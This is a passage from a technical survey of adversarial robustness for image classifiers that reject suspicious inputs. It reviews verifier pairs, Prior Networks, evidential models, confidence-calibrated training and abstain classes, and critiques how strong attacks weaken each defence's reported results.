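Results on clean data partly explain the high bypass rate under PGD. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right on 93.4% and the verifier on 85.7%, so the verifier must have been wrong on at least 7.7% of the images while the classifier was right. But the system rejected only 5.6% of clean images, so its thresholds must be loose enough to accept some images on which the two models disagreed. An attacker can exploit these thresholds by getting modest support for the wrong class from the verifier, without making that class the verifier's first choice.

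Tramèr's plausibility bound gives a sense of what the claim amounts to. For CIFAR-10 the false alarm rate is 5.6%, the share of attacks missed is 57.2% and the ordinary error rate is 7.0%. The accuracy with rejection is then at least

$$1 - (0.056 + 0.572 + 0.070) \approx 30\%$$

at a budget of 8. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with about 30% accuracy at a budget of 4, where one in Tramèr's comparison had already reached 79%. The claim is credible, in contrast to many earlier ones, and it is also modest. The bound counts some images twice, so the figure for these attacks could be as high as about 40%.

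The 30% is an estimate of worst-case accuracy, and an untargeted attacker would probably lower it. The bound assumes the worst attack on each image, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed the wrong class in advance. When Joe and colleagues let the attacker choose any wrong class, the success rate rose from 19% to 40% against their detector and from 15% to 44% against Mądry's method.

### Whether the second model needs the first

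The verifier learns to give attacked images their true labels, so it is itself an adversarially trained classifier, and the defender could use it alone. This would lower accuracy on clean test images from the original classifier's 93.0% to 85.7%, but the pair also rejects some clean images. The pair would accept and correctly classify at least 87.4% of clean images, so its guaranteed advantage over the verifier alone is about 1.7 percentage points. The advantage could be larger if the original classifier gets many of the rejected images wrong.

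The value of that advantage depends on how accurate the verifier is under attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured this during training, under a joint attack, and used it together with clean accuracy to choose which version of the verifier to keep. For the final version, they report only clean accuracy. Suppose the pair manages 30 to 40% under attack with the option to reject. If the verifier alone classifies 45% of images correctly under an untargeted attack with a budget of 8, about what Mądry and colleagues' network achieved, then adding the original classifier mostly hurts, since it sacrifices robustness for a little clean accuracy. If the verifier alone manages only 20%, then detection provides robustness that the verifier lacks by itself.

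The fairest comparison would also let the verifier reject images when its own top probability is low, at the same false alarm rate as the pair. Results from Joe and colleagues suggest that a verifier used this way could be a strong alternative to the pair. Their version of Mądry's classifier had 87% accuracy on clean images and let through 15% of targeted attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. The pair let through 57% at a false alarm rate above 5%, with nearly the same perturbation budget. The networks and attack procedures differed, so the gap could shrink in a direct test, which would need only the models Vashagh and Razavi-Far have already trained.

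## Experiments that keep the right label and raise uncertainty under attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system gets its suspicion score from a second network. A defender can instead train the classifier itself to give attacked images their right labels, but with high uncertainty. If an attack still changes the label, the high uncertainty may expose it. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attackers needed many more gradient steps to evade their detector than to evade the alternatives. But the attack they relied on did not target the uncertainty score directly, so the detector is probably easier to evade than their results suggest. Two later studies of similar models do not settle how hard such detectors are to evade, because neither attacked the label and the uncertainty together.

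### A distribution over predictions

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, while a Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. The Dirichlet has one positive parameter per class, the concentration $\alpha_c$, and the concentrations add up to $\alpha_0$. The predicted probability of class $c$ is the mean, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. For a given mean, the distribution clusters more tightly around it as $\alpha_0$ grows. Concentrations behave rather like counts. Finding 8 cats among 10 animals suggests the same probability as finding 80 among 100, namely 0.8, but the larger sample gives a more certain estimate.

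This lets the model separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from overlapping classes, as when a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog. Knowledge uncertainty comes from an input that is unlike the training data. The mutual information, which Smith and Gal recommend for dropout, measures the second kind. For a Dirichlet distribution, it has an exact formula that needs only one pass through the network:

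$$\text{MI} = \underbrace{-\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}}_{\text{total uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\left[\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\right]}_{\text{data uncertainty}}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. When the concentrations are whole numbers, the bracket equals $\frac{1}{\alpha_c+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{\alpha_0}$. The table compares two Dirichlet distributions over three classes, both with a mean of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

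| Concentrations | Total | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 10, 10) | 100 | 0.639 | 0.629 | 0.010 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 10 | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.084 |

Entropy and top probability are the same in both rows, but mutual information is more than eight times higher in the second. In Malinin and Gales's networks, each concentration is $e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the raw output for class $c$, so adding 2.3 to all three raw outputs turns the second row into the first without changing the class probabilities.

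Malinin and Gales argue that this makes evasion harder, because an attacker who wants to fool the mutual information must get the overall level of the raw outputs right as well as the differences between them. A score based on class probabilities depends only on the differences. However, copying all the raw outputs of a clean image from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would meet both conditions. The extra condition therefore helps only if the attacker can rarely find such outputs within the perturbation budget, which the training aims to ensure.

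### The first attempt

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the same researchers trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10, using a flat target (every concentration equal to one) for images from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. For a second version, they also used the flat target for images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method. This taught the second network to be uncertain about attacked images, but not to classify them correctly.

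The joint success rate is the share of all test images for which the attack both changes the prediction and passes the detector. The detector's threshold was set to make this rate equal the false alarm rate. Ten-step attacks that ignored the detector had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network and against dropout. They reached 80% against the first Prior Network but only 15% against the version trained on attacks. A rate above 50% means that attacked images looked more certain than clean ones, so only the uncertainty of the network trained on attacks was useful against these attacks.

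They then designed an attack to evade detection. It takes the network's output for the clean image, swaps the values of the two most likely classes, and changes the image until the network produces the swapped output. For example, if an ordinary network gives probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for deer, the attacker aims for 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The swap changes the label but not the entropy. Against the ordinary network, the attack produced the chosen class almost every time and left the distribution of entropies indistinguishable from that of clean images.

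The two Prior Networks predicted the chosen class only 45% and 40% of the time, even after many more steps, and their AUC fell by only about ten points. But the researchers attacked them with a different objective, which swapped concentrations instead of probabilities. In 2019 they found that this objective is harder to optimise and gives weaker attacks, so the 2018 comparison favoured the Prior Networks.

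### A sharp target for clean images and a flatter one for attacks

In the 2019 version, attacked images keep their right label in training. For an image of class $c$, the target concentration is $\beta + 1$ for that class and 1 for every other class. Malinin and Gales set $\beta$ to 100 for clean images and 1 for attacked images. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the targets work out as follows:

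| Image | Right class | Each other class | Total | Probability of right class | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 101 | 1 | 110 | 92% | 0.035 |
| Attacked | 2 | 1 | 11 | 18% | 0.343 |

On attacked images, the network should still rank the right class first, but by a small margin, and the mutual information should be about ten times that of a clean image. An attacker may therefore find it easy to change the label, but should find it much harder to make the network confident in a wrong one.

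The loss used to train the network on these targets also matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. The 2018 networks used the forward divergence, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything likely under the target. Suppose half of a group of similar, blurred images are labelled "cat" and half "dog". Averaged over the group, the target has two separate peaks. A single Dirichlet distribution can cover both only by spreading out, so the network treats a familiar but ambiguous image as an unfamiliar one.

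The reverse divergence swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, c) = \text{KL}\left[\,\text{Dir}(\alpha(x)) \;\|\; \text{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\right]$$

where $\beta^{(c)}$ stands for the full set of target concentrations for class $c$. Averaging this loss over the labels is equivalent to using a single target whose concentrations are the average of the individual ones. With three classes, (101, 1, 1) for cat and (1, 101, 1) for dog average to (51, 51, 1). That distribution has a high entropy, 0.74, but a mutual information of only 0.009, which is right for an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. The change also improved ordinary accuracy. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward divergence and 7.5% with the reverse one, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary classifier.

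Adversarial training creates a similar conflict because an image with a tiny perturbation is almost identical to its clean original but has a very different target. With the reverse divergence, the network can output concentrations between the two targets, so its uncertainty can rise gradually with the size of the perturbation.

For each training image, Malinin and Gales drew a random perturbation size, typically up to about 30 on the 0–255 scale, and took one gradient step towards a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred on a random wrong class. A sharp distribution has low mutual information, so a successful attack both changes the label and evades the detector, which makes the training detector-aware. On CIFAR-10, they weighted the loss on attacked images thirty times as heavily as the loss on clean ones.

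### What the extra computation proves

Malinin and Gales tested the network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, at an L-infinity budget of 30, nearly four times the usual one. The attack again tried to swap the two most likely classes. They compared the Prior Network with an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained classifier, and dropout versions of both.

On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate after 1,000 steps was 25% against the Prior Network and 50% against the others, the same as for a detector that guesses. Dropout was only slightly harder to evade than a single network. On CIFAR-100, the Prior Network's advantage was smaller, but attacks on it still needed far more steps than attacks on the others. Malinin and Gales concluded that evading the Prior Network takes more computation, which is a weaker claim than robustness. An attacker can run 1,000 gradient steps on a small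 image, and the extra computation may reflect a poor search method rather than a lack of successful attacks.

A better attack would probably do more damage, mainly because this one did not target the mutual information. It tried to match swapped class probabilities, which are the same for Dirichlet concentrations of (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1), so the objective did not reward raising the total concentration. Malinin and Gales also tried swapping the concentrations themselves, but that attack was worse at both changing the label and evading detection. They suggest that two Dirichlet distributions concentrated on different classes barely overlap, which makes the divergence between them difficult to optimise. An attacker could avoid that problem by matching raw outputs instead, or by lowering the mutual information in a second stage, in the style of PGD+.

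Tramèr's plausibility check also casts doubt on the result. At the reported threshold, the false alarm rate is 25%. If the network misclassified about 8% of clean images, as the 2018 version did, its accuracy with rejection would be at least

$$1 - (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.08) = 42\%$$

at a budget of 30. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 42% accuracy at a budget of 15. In Tramèr's comparison, a leading classifier from 2021 had 44% at a budget of 13. It seems unlikely that a 2019 network trained on one-step attacks was about as robust, so the attack probably missed many adversarial examples.

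The comparison with adversarial training is also weaker than it sounds. The adversarially trained classifier had learned from one-step attacks too, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gives no robustness to PGD at large budgets. The experiment shows that a flatter target helped under this attack when both networks trained on one-step attacks, but not that the Prior Network would beat a PGD-trained classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs.

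A false alarm rate of 25% would be unacceptable in most applications. A stricter limit would let more attacks through, so at a false alarm rate of 5% the joint success rate would be at least 25% and probably higher.

Attacks computed on a second Prior Network, trained the same way from a different random start, failed completely. This is encouraging but does not rule out gradient masking, because the second network would have the same kind of gradients as the first. An L2 version of the attack was slightly more successful than the L-infinity version. Malinin and Gales did not adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack to their networks and left that test for future work.

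### Attacks on other Dirichlet models

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four kinds of Dirichlet model. One was a Prior Network trained with the reverse divergence, using unfamiliar images but no attacks. PostNet bases its concentrations on how common similar inputs were in training. DDNet compresses an ensemble of networks into one. EvNet, an evidential network, estimates the evidence for each class and adds one to get the concentration.

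They first used PGD to attack only the labels. They scored uncertainty with the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, another uncertainty score, and measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing gives 50% on this measure and the worst possible ranking gives about 31%. Then they retrained the models with attacked images added to the training data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

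| Model | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Detection, ordinary training | Detection, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 54.0% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| PostNet | 13.2% | 12.8% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| DDNet | 20.5% | 23.6% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| EvNet | 11.5% | 14.6% | 46.3% | 48.9% |

Detection was close to guessing before adversarial training and barely changed after it. At a distance of 4, all four normally trained models scored below 43%, and PostNet and DDNet were close to the worst possible score. The attacker caused these low scores without trying to lower the uncertainty.

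This is clear evidence against Dirichlet models with ordinary training, but not against the remedy. Kopetzki and colleagues' adversarial training hardly improved accuracy under attack either, so it seems to have been too weak to test the remedy well. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, a benchmark by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), adversarially trained networks classified more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at almost the same L2 budget. The central feature of Malinin and Gales's method is a flatter target for attacked images, but Kopetzki and colleagues added attacked images to the training data without one.

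Their second type of attack changes the uncertainty, regardless of the label. They used it on models that had to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the models had not seen in training. Without an attack, the models' AUCs ranged from 62% to 88%. When the attacker altered the house numbers to look familiar, again at a distance of 0.5, the AUCs fell to between 15% and 48%. When the attacker instead altered the CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar, the AUCs fell to between 14% and 30%. An attacker can therefore also make a system reject ordinary inputs, which may be enough to disrupt a service.

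PostNet's results show that testing with only label attacks can make an uncertainty score look robust, because those attacks don't target the score. With mutual information as the score, PostNet's detection of label attacks on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the attack, reaching 80.7% at a distance of 4. But when the attacker altered images of house numbers to lower the mutual information, the AUC fell from 82.9% to 8.9% at a distance of only 0.5.

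Kopetzki and colleagues also looked for guarantees that do not depend on any attack. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the share of votes to prove that no change within some radius alters the majority decision. The decision here was whether an image is familiar. At the lowest noise level, they could certify the correct answer for the following shares of images with the Prior Network:

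| Training | CIFAR-10 images certified as familiar | House numbers certified as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| With label attacks | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| With uncertainty attacks | 1.1% | 99.2% |

Both kinds of adversarial training mostly pushed the network towards giving the same answer for every image, and neither made it better at telling the two groups apart. Training with random noise gave more balanced results for the other three models, such as 68.6% and 86.3% for DDNet. These results suggest that a defender who trains a model to be uncertain under attack should also check that it stays certain about slightly altered clean inputs.

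### Evidential models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose detectors based on evidential networks. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes one for vision sensors, cites recent studies as evidence that evidential learning improves the detection of adversarial inputs. But evidential models usually include a penalty for evidence supporting wrong classes, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training is sensitive to the strength of this penalty and can become ineffective. Sournac and colleagues likewise found that their evidential model was most robust at intermediate penalty strengths.

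Unlike Malinin and Gales's method, their evidential adversarial training aims to make the network give a clean image and its attacked version the same Dirichlet distribution. The training attack searches for the change to the image that moves the logarithms of the concentrations furthest, and the network learns to reduce that movement. If this works, attacked images keep their right label and their confidence, and the uncertainty score only has to catch the failures.

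Sournac and colleagues compared the method with six kinds of adversarial training, using the same network, L-infinity budget of 8 and training conditions. Their main measure is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. If a network misclassifies half its inputs, random rejection gives 25% and perfect rejection gives 12.5%. The table shows averages over clean CIFAR-10 images and images attacked with AutoAttack.

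| Training method | Accuracy | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 68.1% | 7.9% |
| IKL-AT | 69.9% | 8.0% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 70.3% | 7.7% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.5% |

IKL-AT, a recent method that also aligns clean and attacked predictions, was more accurate than Mądry's method but let through slightly more errors, so a more robust label does not guarantee better uncertainty. The evidential method improved both the label's robustness and the uncertainty.

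Its advantage on attacked images depends on the test, however. When all methods used entropy as the score and faced 100 steps of PGD, accepted errors on attacked images were 13.1% for the evidential method and 13.4% for TRADES with weight perturbation under one image-augmentation scheme, and 13.2% and 13.3% under the other. Most of the remaining advantage was on clean images.

AutoAttack also seems to produce errors that are easier to detect than those from PGD. With Mądry's method, accepted errors were 12.2% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under 100 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack is better at changing labels. AutoAttack normally stops once the label changes, and returns the original image if it can't change the label. The detector then has to separate barely successful attacks from untouched images, which is much easier than detecting attacks that continue until the network is confident in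 the wrong label.

Sournac and colleagues also replaced their training attack with one that targets only the label. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.3%, and accepted errors fell from 6.7% to 6.4%. Targeting the uncertainty during training therefore brought no clear benefit in their tests. But those tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which target only the label, so the results don't show whether targeting the uncertainty in training helps against an attacker who also tries to lower the entropy.

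## Experiments that push the model to low confidence under attack

Malinin and Gales trained their network to keep ranking the right class first under attack, by a small margin. A defender can instead train the network to give every class equal probability on attacked inputs, so that a confidence threshold rejects them. Stutz and colleagues tried this in 2020, and their network did about as well as adversarial training against the kind of attack used in training, and often much better against other kinds. Later researchers tested the method with stronger attacks, and its advantage over adversarial training against L-infinity attacks on colour images disappeared. Of the related methods, only one clearly beat an adversarially trained classifier with a confidence threshold when tested against strong attacks. It rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer for nearby inputs.

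### A target that slides towards a uniform guess

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right label everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why it fails just outside the budget. Confidence in one class can't extend indefinitely, because inputs far enough away belong to other classes, and the training doesn't specify where it should end. If confidence has instead fallen to a uniform guess by the edge of the budget, the network may stay unsure beyond it, since a uniform guess can continue at any distance.

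Their method is called confidence-calibrated adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the defender does the following:

1. Leave half of the images clean and keep their true labels.
2. For each of the others, search for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in any wrong class:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

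3. Mix the true label with a uniform guess over the $K$ classes, according to the size of that perturbation:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

4. Update the network on both halves.

After training, the system rejects any input whose top probability is below a threshold.

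The usual attack lowers the probability of the true class, so it may produce low-confidence mistakes that the system would reject anyway. The attack in step 2 searches for high-confidence mistakes, which makes the training detector-aware.

The exponent $\rho$ controls how fast the target slides. Stutz and colleagues set it to 10, which with ten classes gives these targets:

| Perturbation, as a share of the budget | λ | Right class | Each other class |
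|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On SVHN, the rejection threshold was about 0.6. The target confidence falls below that at 6% of the attack budget, which is less than half a step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The training therefore teaches the network to reject almost any image that an attacker has altered, including images it could easily have classified.

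This training does little to stop attacks from changing the predicted label. Without the confidence threshold, an attack made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify 95.0% of images, compared with 61.3% for ordinary adversarial training. But the network's error rate on clean images was 10.1%, lower than the 16.6% for adversarial training on half-clean batches, though higher than the 8.3% for training without attacks.

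### A case where adversarial training must make mistakes

Stutz and colleagues use a small example to explain the better clean accuracy. Suppose the only natural inputs are the numbers 0 and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is also the attacker's budget. The input 0 belongs to class 2 and makes up 30% of the data, while $\epsilon$ belongs to class 1 and makes up the other 70%. A classifier could easily get both right, but an attacker can turn either into the other.

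When half of each batch is clean, the network trains at each point on both the clean input from that point and the attacked input that has moved there. Ordinary adversarial training gives the attacked input its original label. The new method splits the attacked input's weight evenly between the classes, because the perturbation uses the whole budget. The best probability for class 1 at a point is that class's share of the total weight there.

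| Training | Point | Weight from the clean input | Weight from the attacked input | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 0 | 0.3 for class 2 | 0.7 for class 1 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary adversarial | ε | 0.7 for class 1 | 0.3 for class 2 | 0.70 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 0 | 0.3 for class 2 | 0.35 for each class | 0.35 |
| Confidence-calibrated | ε | 0.7 for class 1 | 0.15 for each class | 0.85 |

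Ordinary adversarial training predicts class 1 at both points, so it gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. Training on attacked inputs alone gives the same result. The new method classifies both points correctly, and would do so for any target whose $\lambda$ is below 3/7 at the edge of the budget.

The example shows only that the method can preserve clean accuracy. An attacker who moves the input from 0 to $\epsilon$ still gets the wrong label, with confidence 0.85. The clean input at 0 has confidence 0.65, so any threshold that rejects the attack also rejects the clean input. The example also needs two natural inputs of different classes within the perturbation budget of each other, and the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that this does not happen.

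### The worst case over seven attacks

Stutz and colleagues tested their networks with seven attacks, some with up to 50 random restarts or 5,000 steps. Two attacks followed gradients, one to raise the ordinary loss and the other to raise the confidence in a wrong class. The other five used only the network's outputs. For each of 1,000 test images, they pooled the results of all attacks and restarts and kept the adversarial example with the highest confidence. They chose the rejection threshold on separate clean images so that the system rejected at most 1% of those it classified correctly.

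The table shows their robust error with rejection, which excludes images that have no accepted version within the budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 0.03 is about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Training used only L-infinity attacks.

| System | SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | SVHN, L2 2.0 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | CIFAR-10, L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
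| Ordinary training | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, half-clean batches | 56.0% | 99.4% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 48.3% | 99.5% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |
| TRADES, larger network | not tested | not tested | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| Feature-distance detector | 73.0% | 78.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% |
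| Feature-density detector | 91.0% | 92.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 70.6% |

Against the L-infinity attack used in training, the new method did best on SVHN but worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES did much better on CIFAR-10, with a network about ten times as large. The two detectors in the last rows, which had no adversarial training, failed on nearly all CIFAR-10 images even though the attacks did not target these detectors.

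The L2 results, which look like the method's main success, understate the error because the L2 attacks clearly missed adversarial examples that the L-infinity attacks had found. A change of at most 0.03 to each of an image's 3,072 values has an L2 length of at most 1.66, so every L-infinity attack at 0.03 also fits within the L2 budget of 2.0. The L2 error should therefore be at least about as high as the L-infinity error, but on CIFAR-10 it was 52.2%, compared with 68.4%. A few images may have an accepted version only within the larger L2 budget, but even allowing for them, the L2 error must be at least about 65%. On SVHN, it must be at least 38%, not the measured 29%.

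The method also outperformed adversarial training against two less common attacks. When an attacker started from random noise and raised the network's confidence, the method's CIFAR-10 system rejected every resulting input, while adversarially trained networks accepted at least 72%. When the attacker could change only a three-pixel border, the method's error on CIFAR-10 was 66.1%, compared with 78.7% for adversarial training on batches in which half the images were clean.

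### How much one attack can miss

On SVHN, the best single run against the new method reached an error of 23.6%, and the next best reached 13.7%. The worst case over all runs was 39.1%. Against adversarial training on half-clean batches, the best single run reached 52.1%, and the worst case was 56.0%. A tester who relied on the best single run would therefore have missed about 40% of the new method's measured errors, compared with about 7% for adversarial training.

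The details of the attack mattered just as much. Stutz and colleagues added backtracking to PGD, so the attack keeps a step only if it raises confidence in the wrong class and otherwise tries a smaller step. They also found that starting from the unaltered image worked better than starting from a random point nearby. The table shows the error on SVHN for several versions of the confidence attack.

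| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 40 steps, backtracking | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps, backtracking | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps, backtracking | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps, backtracking | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps, backtracking, random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |

If tested with only the simplest attack, the method would have appeared almost perfectly robust. The training attack used only 40 steps, and an attack of that length still found very little after training.

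Stutz and colleagues take the need for many restarts as a sign that their method is harder to break, but it also suggests that the attacks often missed adversarial examples that exist. The method is designed to make confidence drop steeply and then stay almost flat, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow. If each new attack succeeds on images that the others missed, the next attack probably will too.

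### What stronger attacks found

Chen and colleagues retrained the method in 2023 and attacked it again. Stutz and colleagues had raised the model's confidence in whichever wrong class was most likely at each step, so the search could switch classes. Chen and colleagues instead ran a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes, with three step sizes and several restarts, and kept the most confident result. They measured accuracy with rejection as Tramèr did, counting the rejection of a clean image as an error but not the rejection of an altered one.

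| Data and L-infinity budget | Confidence-calibrated, original attack | Confidence-calibrated, one attack per class | Adversarial training with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

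The last column gives results for the new attack combined with AutoAttack. The method lost its lead over adversarial training on SVHN and fell far behind it on CIFAR-10. Only on MNIST, the method kept a large advantage against the 16/255 attacks, which are larger than any used in training and were supposed to be its strength.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness. It measures accuracy on the inputs the system accepts when it rejects at most 5% of correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the confidence-calibrated network scored 51.7% under 100 steps of PGD, but 34.2% under an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn. TRADES fell less, from 57.6% to 53.7%. Neither attack was designed to pass the rejection threshold, although pushing an input hard towards one wrong class also raises the model's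 confidence in that class.

Chen and colleagues tested only L-infinity attacks, so it remains open whether confidence-calibrated training helps against L2 attacks. Under PGD at an L2 distance of 0.5, Pang and colleagues measured 67.1% for the confidence-calibrated network and 69.1% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold, so the method showed no advantage at that small budget. It may still help at 2.0, where adversarial training fails almost completely, but nobody has repeated the test there with one attack per class.

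### A separate class for rejected inputs

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, gave the network an extra output class, "abstain". Certified detectors use the same device, but Laidlaw and Feizi trained theirs on ordinary attacks. For an attacked image with true class $y$, one of their two losses is

$$\ell = -\log\left(p_y(\tilde x) + p_a(\tilde x)\right)$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of abstaining. Suppose an attacked cat gets 0.10 for "cat", 0.85 for "abstain" and 0.05 for "dog". The ordinary loss would be 2.3, but this one is only 0.05, because the system is safe whether it answers "cat" or abstains. On clean images, the network still has to give the true class. A weight on the attack loss sets the balance between the two.

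The informed attack must raise a wrong class above both the true class and "abstain":

$$\max_{i \neq y,a} z_i(\tilde x) - \max\left(z_y(\tilde x), z_a(\tilde x)\right)$$

If the raw outputs are 3 for "cat" (the true class), 4 for "dog" and 5 for "abstain", an ordinary attack has already succeeded, since "dog" scores higher than "cat". The informed attack has not yet succeeded, because it also needs "dog" to score higher than "abstain", and that difference is still 4 − 5 = −1.

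When Laidlaw and Feizi trained with such attacks by simply maximising the training loss, they encountered gradient masking and training often failed. Networks trained against one version of the attack tended to be weak against another, so the researchers switched between versions at random. They also reduced the step size during each attack, because large steps could jump over narrow gaps between the region for the true class and the region for "abstain".

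They tested the result with six informed attacks and counted an image as broken if any succeeded. For comparison, they built a system that rejects inputs too close to the decision boundary of an adversarially trained classifier. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| System | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
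| Rejects within 4/255 of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstain class, weight 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| Abstain class, weight 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Abstain class, weight 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

With a high weight, attacks rarely succeed, but the system rejects nearly half of all clean images. The shares of clean images rejected and images broken total 59% to 67% for every version Laidlaw and Feizi trained, compared with 51% for the classifier that never rejects. Some images count twice in that sum, so the combined error may be lower, but these figures do not show an overall gain. Laidlaw and Feizi found that their best versions slightly beat the boundary rule. One of these, trained with their other loss, classified 64.4% of clean images correctly, and attacks broke 28.2%.

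Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in problems with two classes. Abstaining can make a classifier more robust only by lowering its performance on unaltered data, no matter how the defender chooses which inputs to reject. Their experiments on MNIST suggest that the same holds with more classes.

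In later tests, the abstain class did worse than a plain confidence threshold. Pang and colleagues retrained Laidlaw and Feizi's method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy on accepted inputs was 51.7% under PGD and 46.2% under the attack on each wrong class, while ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold scored 57.3% under PGD. Chen and colleagues trained a different abstain-class network, using the design of Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter with PGD instead of certified bounds. It reached 33.8% on SVHN, compared with 46.1% for the confidence threshold. It rejected none of the clean SVHN images, so it may have learned not to use the extra class.

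Researchers have also added extra classes for purposes other than rejecting inputs. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes "dummy" classes for attacked images that the network struggles to assign to their true class. An attack that only lowers the true class's score can move an image into a dummy class, where it does no harm, so the defence looks stronger than it is. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes an attack that accounts for the dummy classes and breaks such defences.

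### Correcting the confidence

Pang and colleagues start from true confidence, the probability that the network assigns to the true class, which would be an excellent score for deciding which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 53.6% of PGD-attacked images correctly. Rejecting images by top probability raised this accuracy to 57.2%, and rejecting them by true confidence raised it to 88.8%.

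The gap arises because, when the top probability is above one half, a threshold of one half on true confidence (the probability given to the true class) separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. If the prediction is right, true confidence equals the top probability, so it is above one half. If the prediction is wrong, the true class can have at most the remaining probability, so true confidence is below one half.

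The defender doesn't know the true class, of course, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate true confidence. It reads the classifier's last features and outputs a factor $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system scores an input by

$$\text{rectified confidence} = A(x)\cdot \max_k p_k(x)$$

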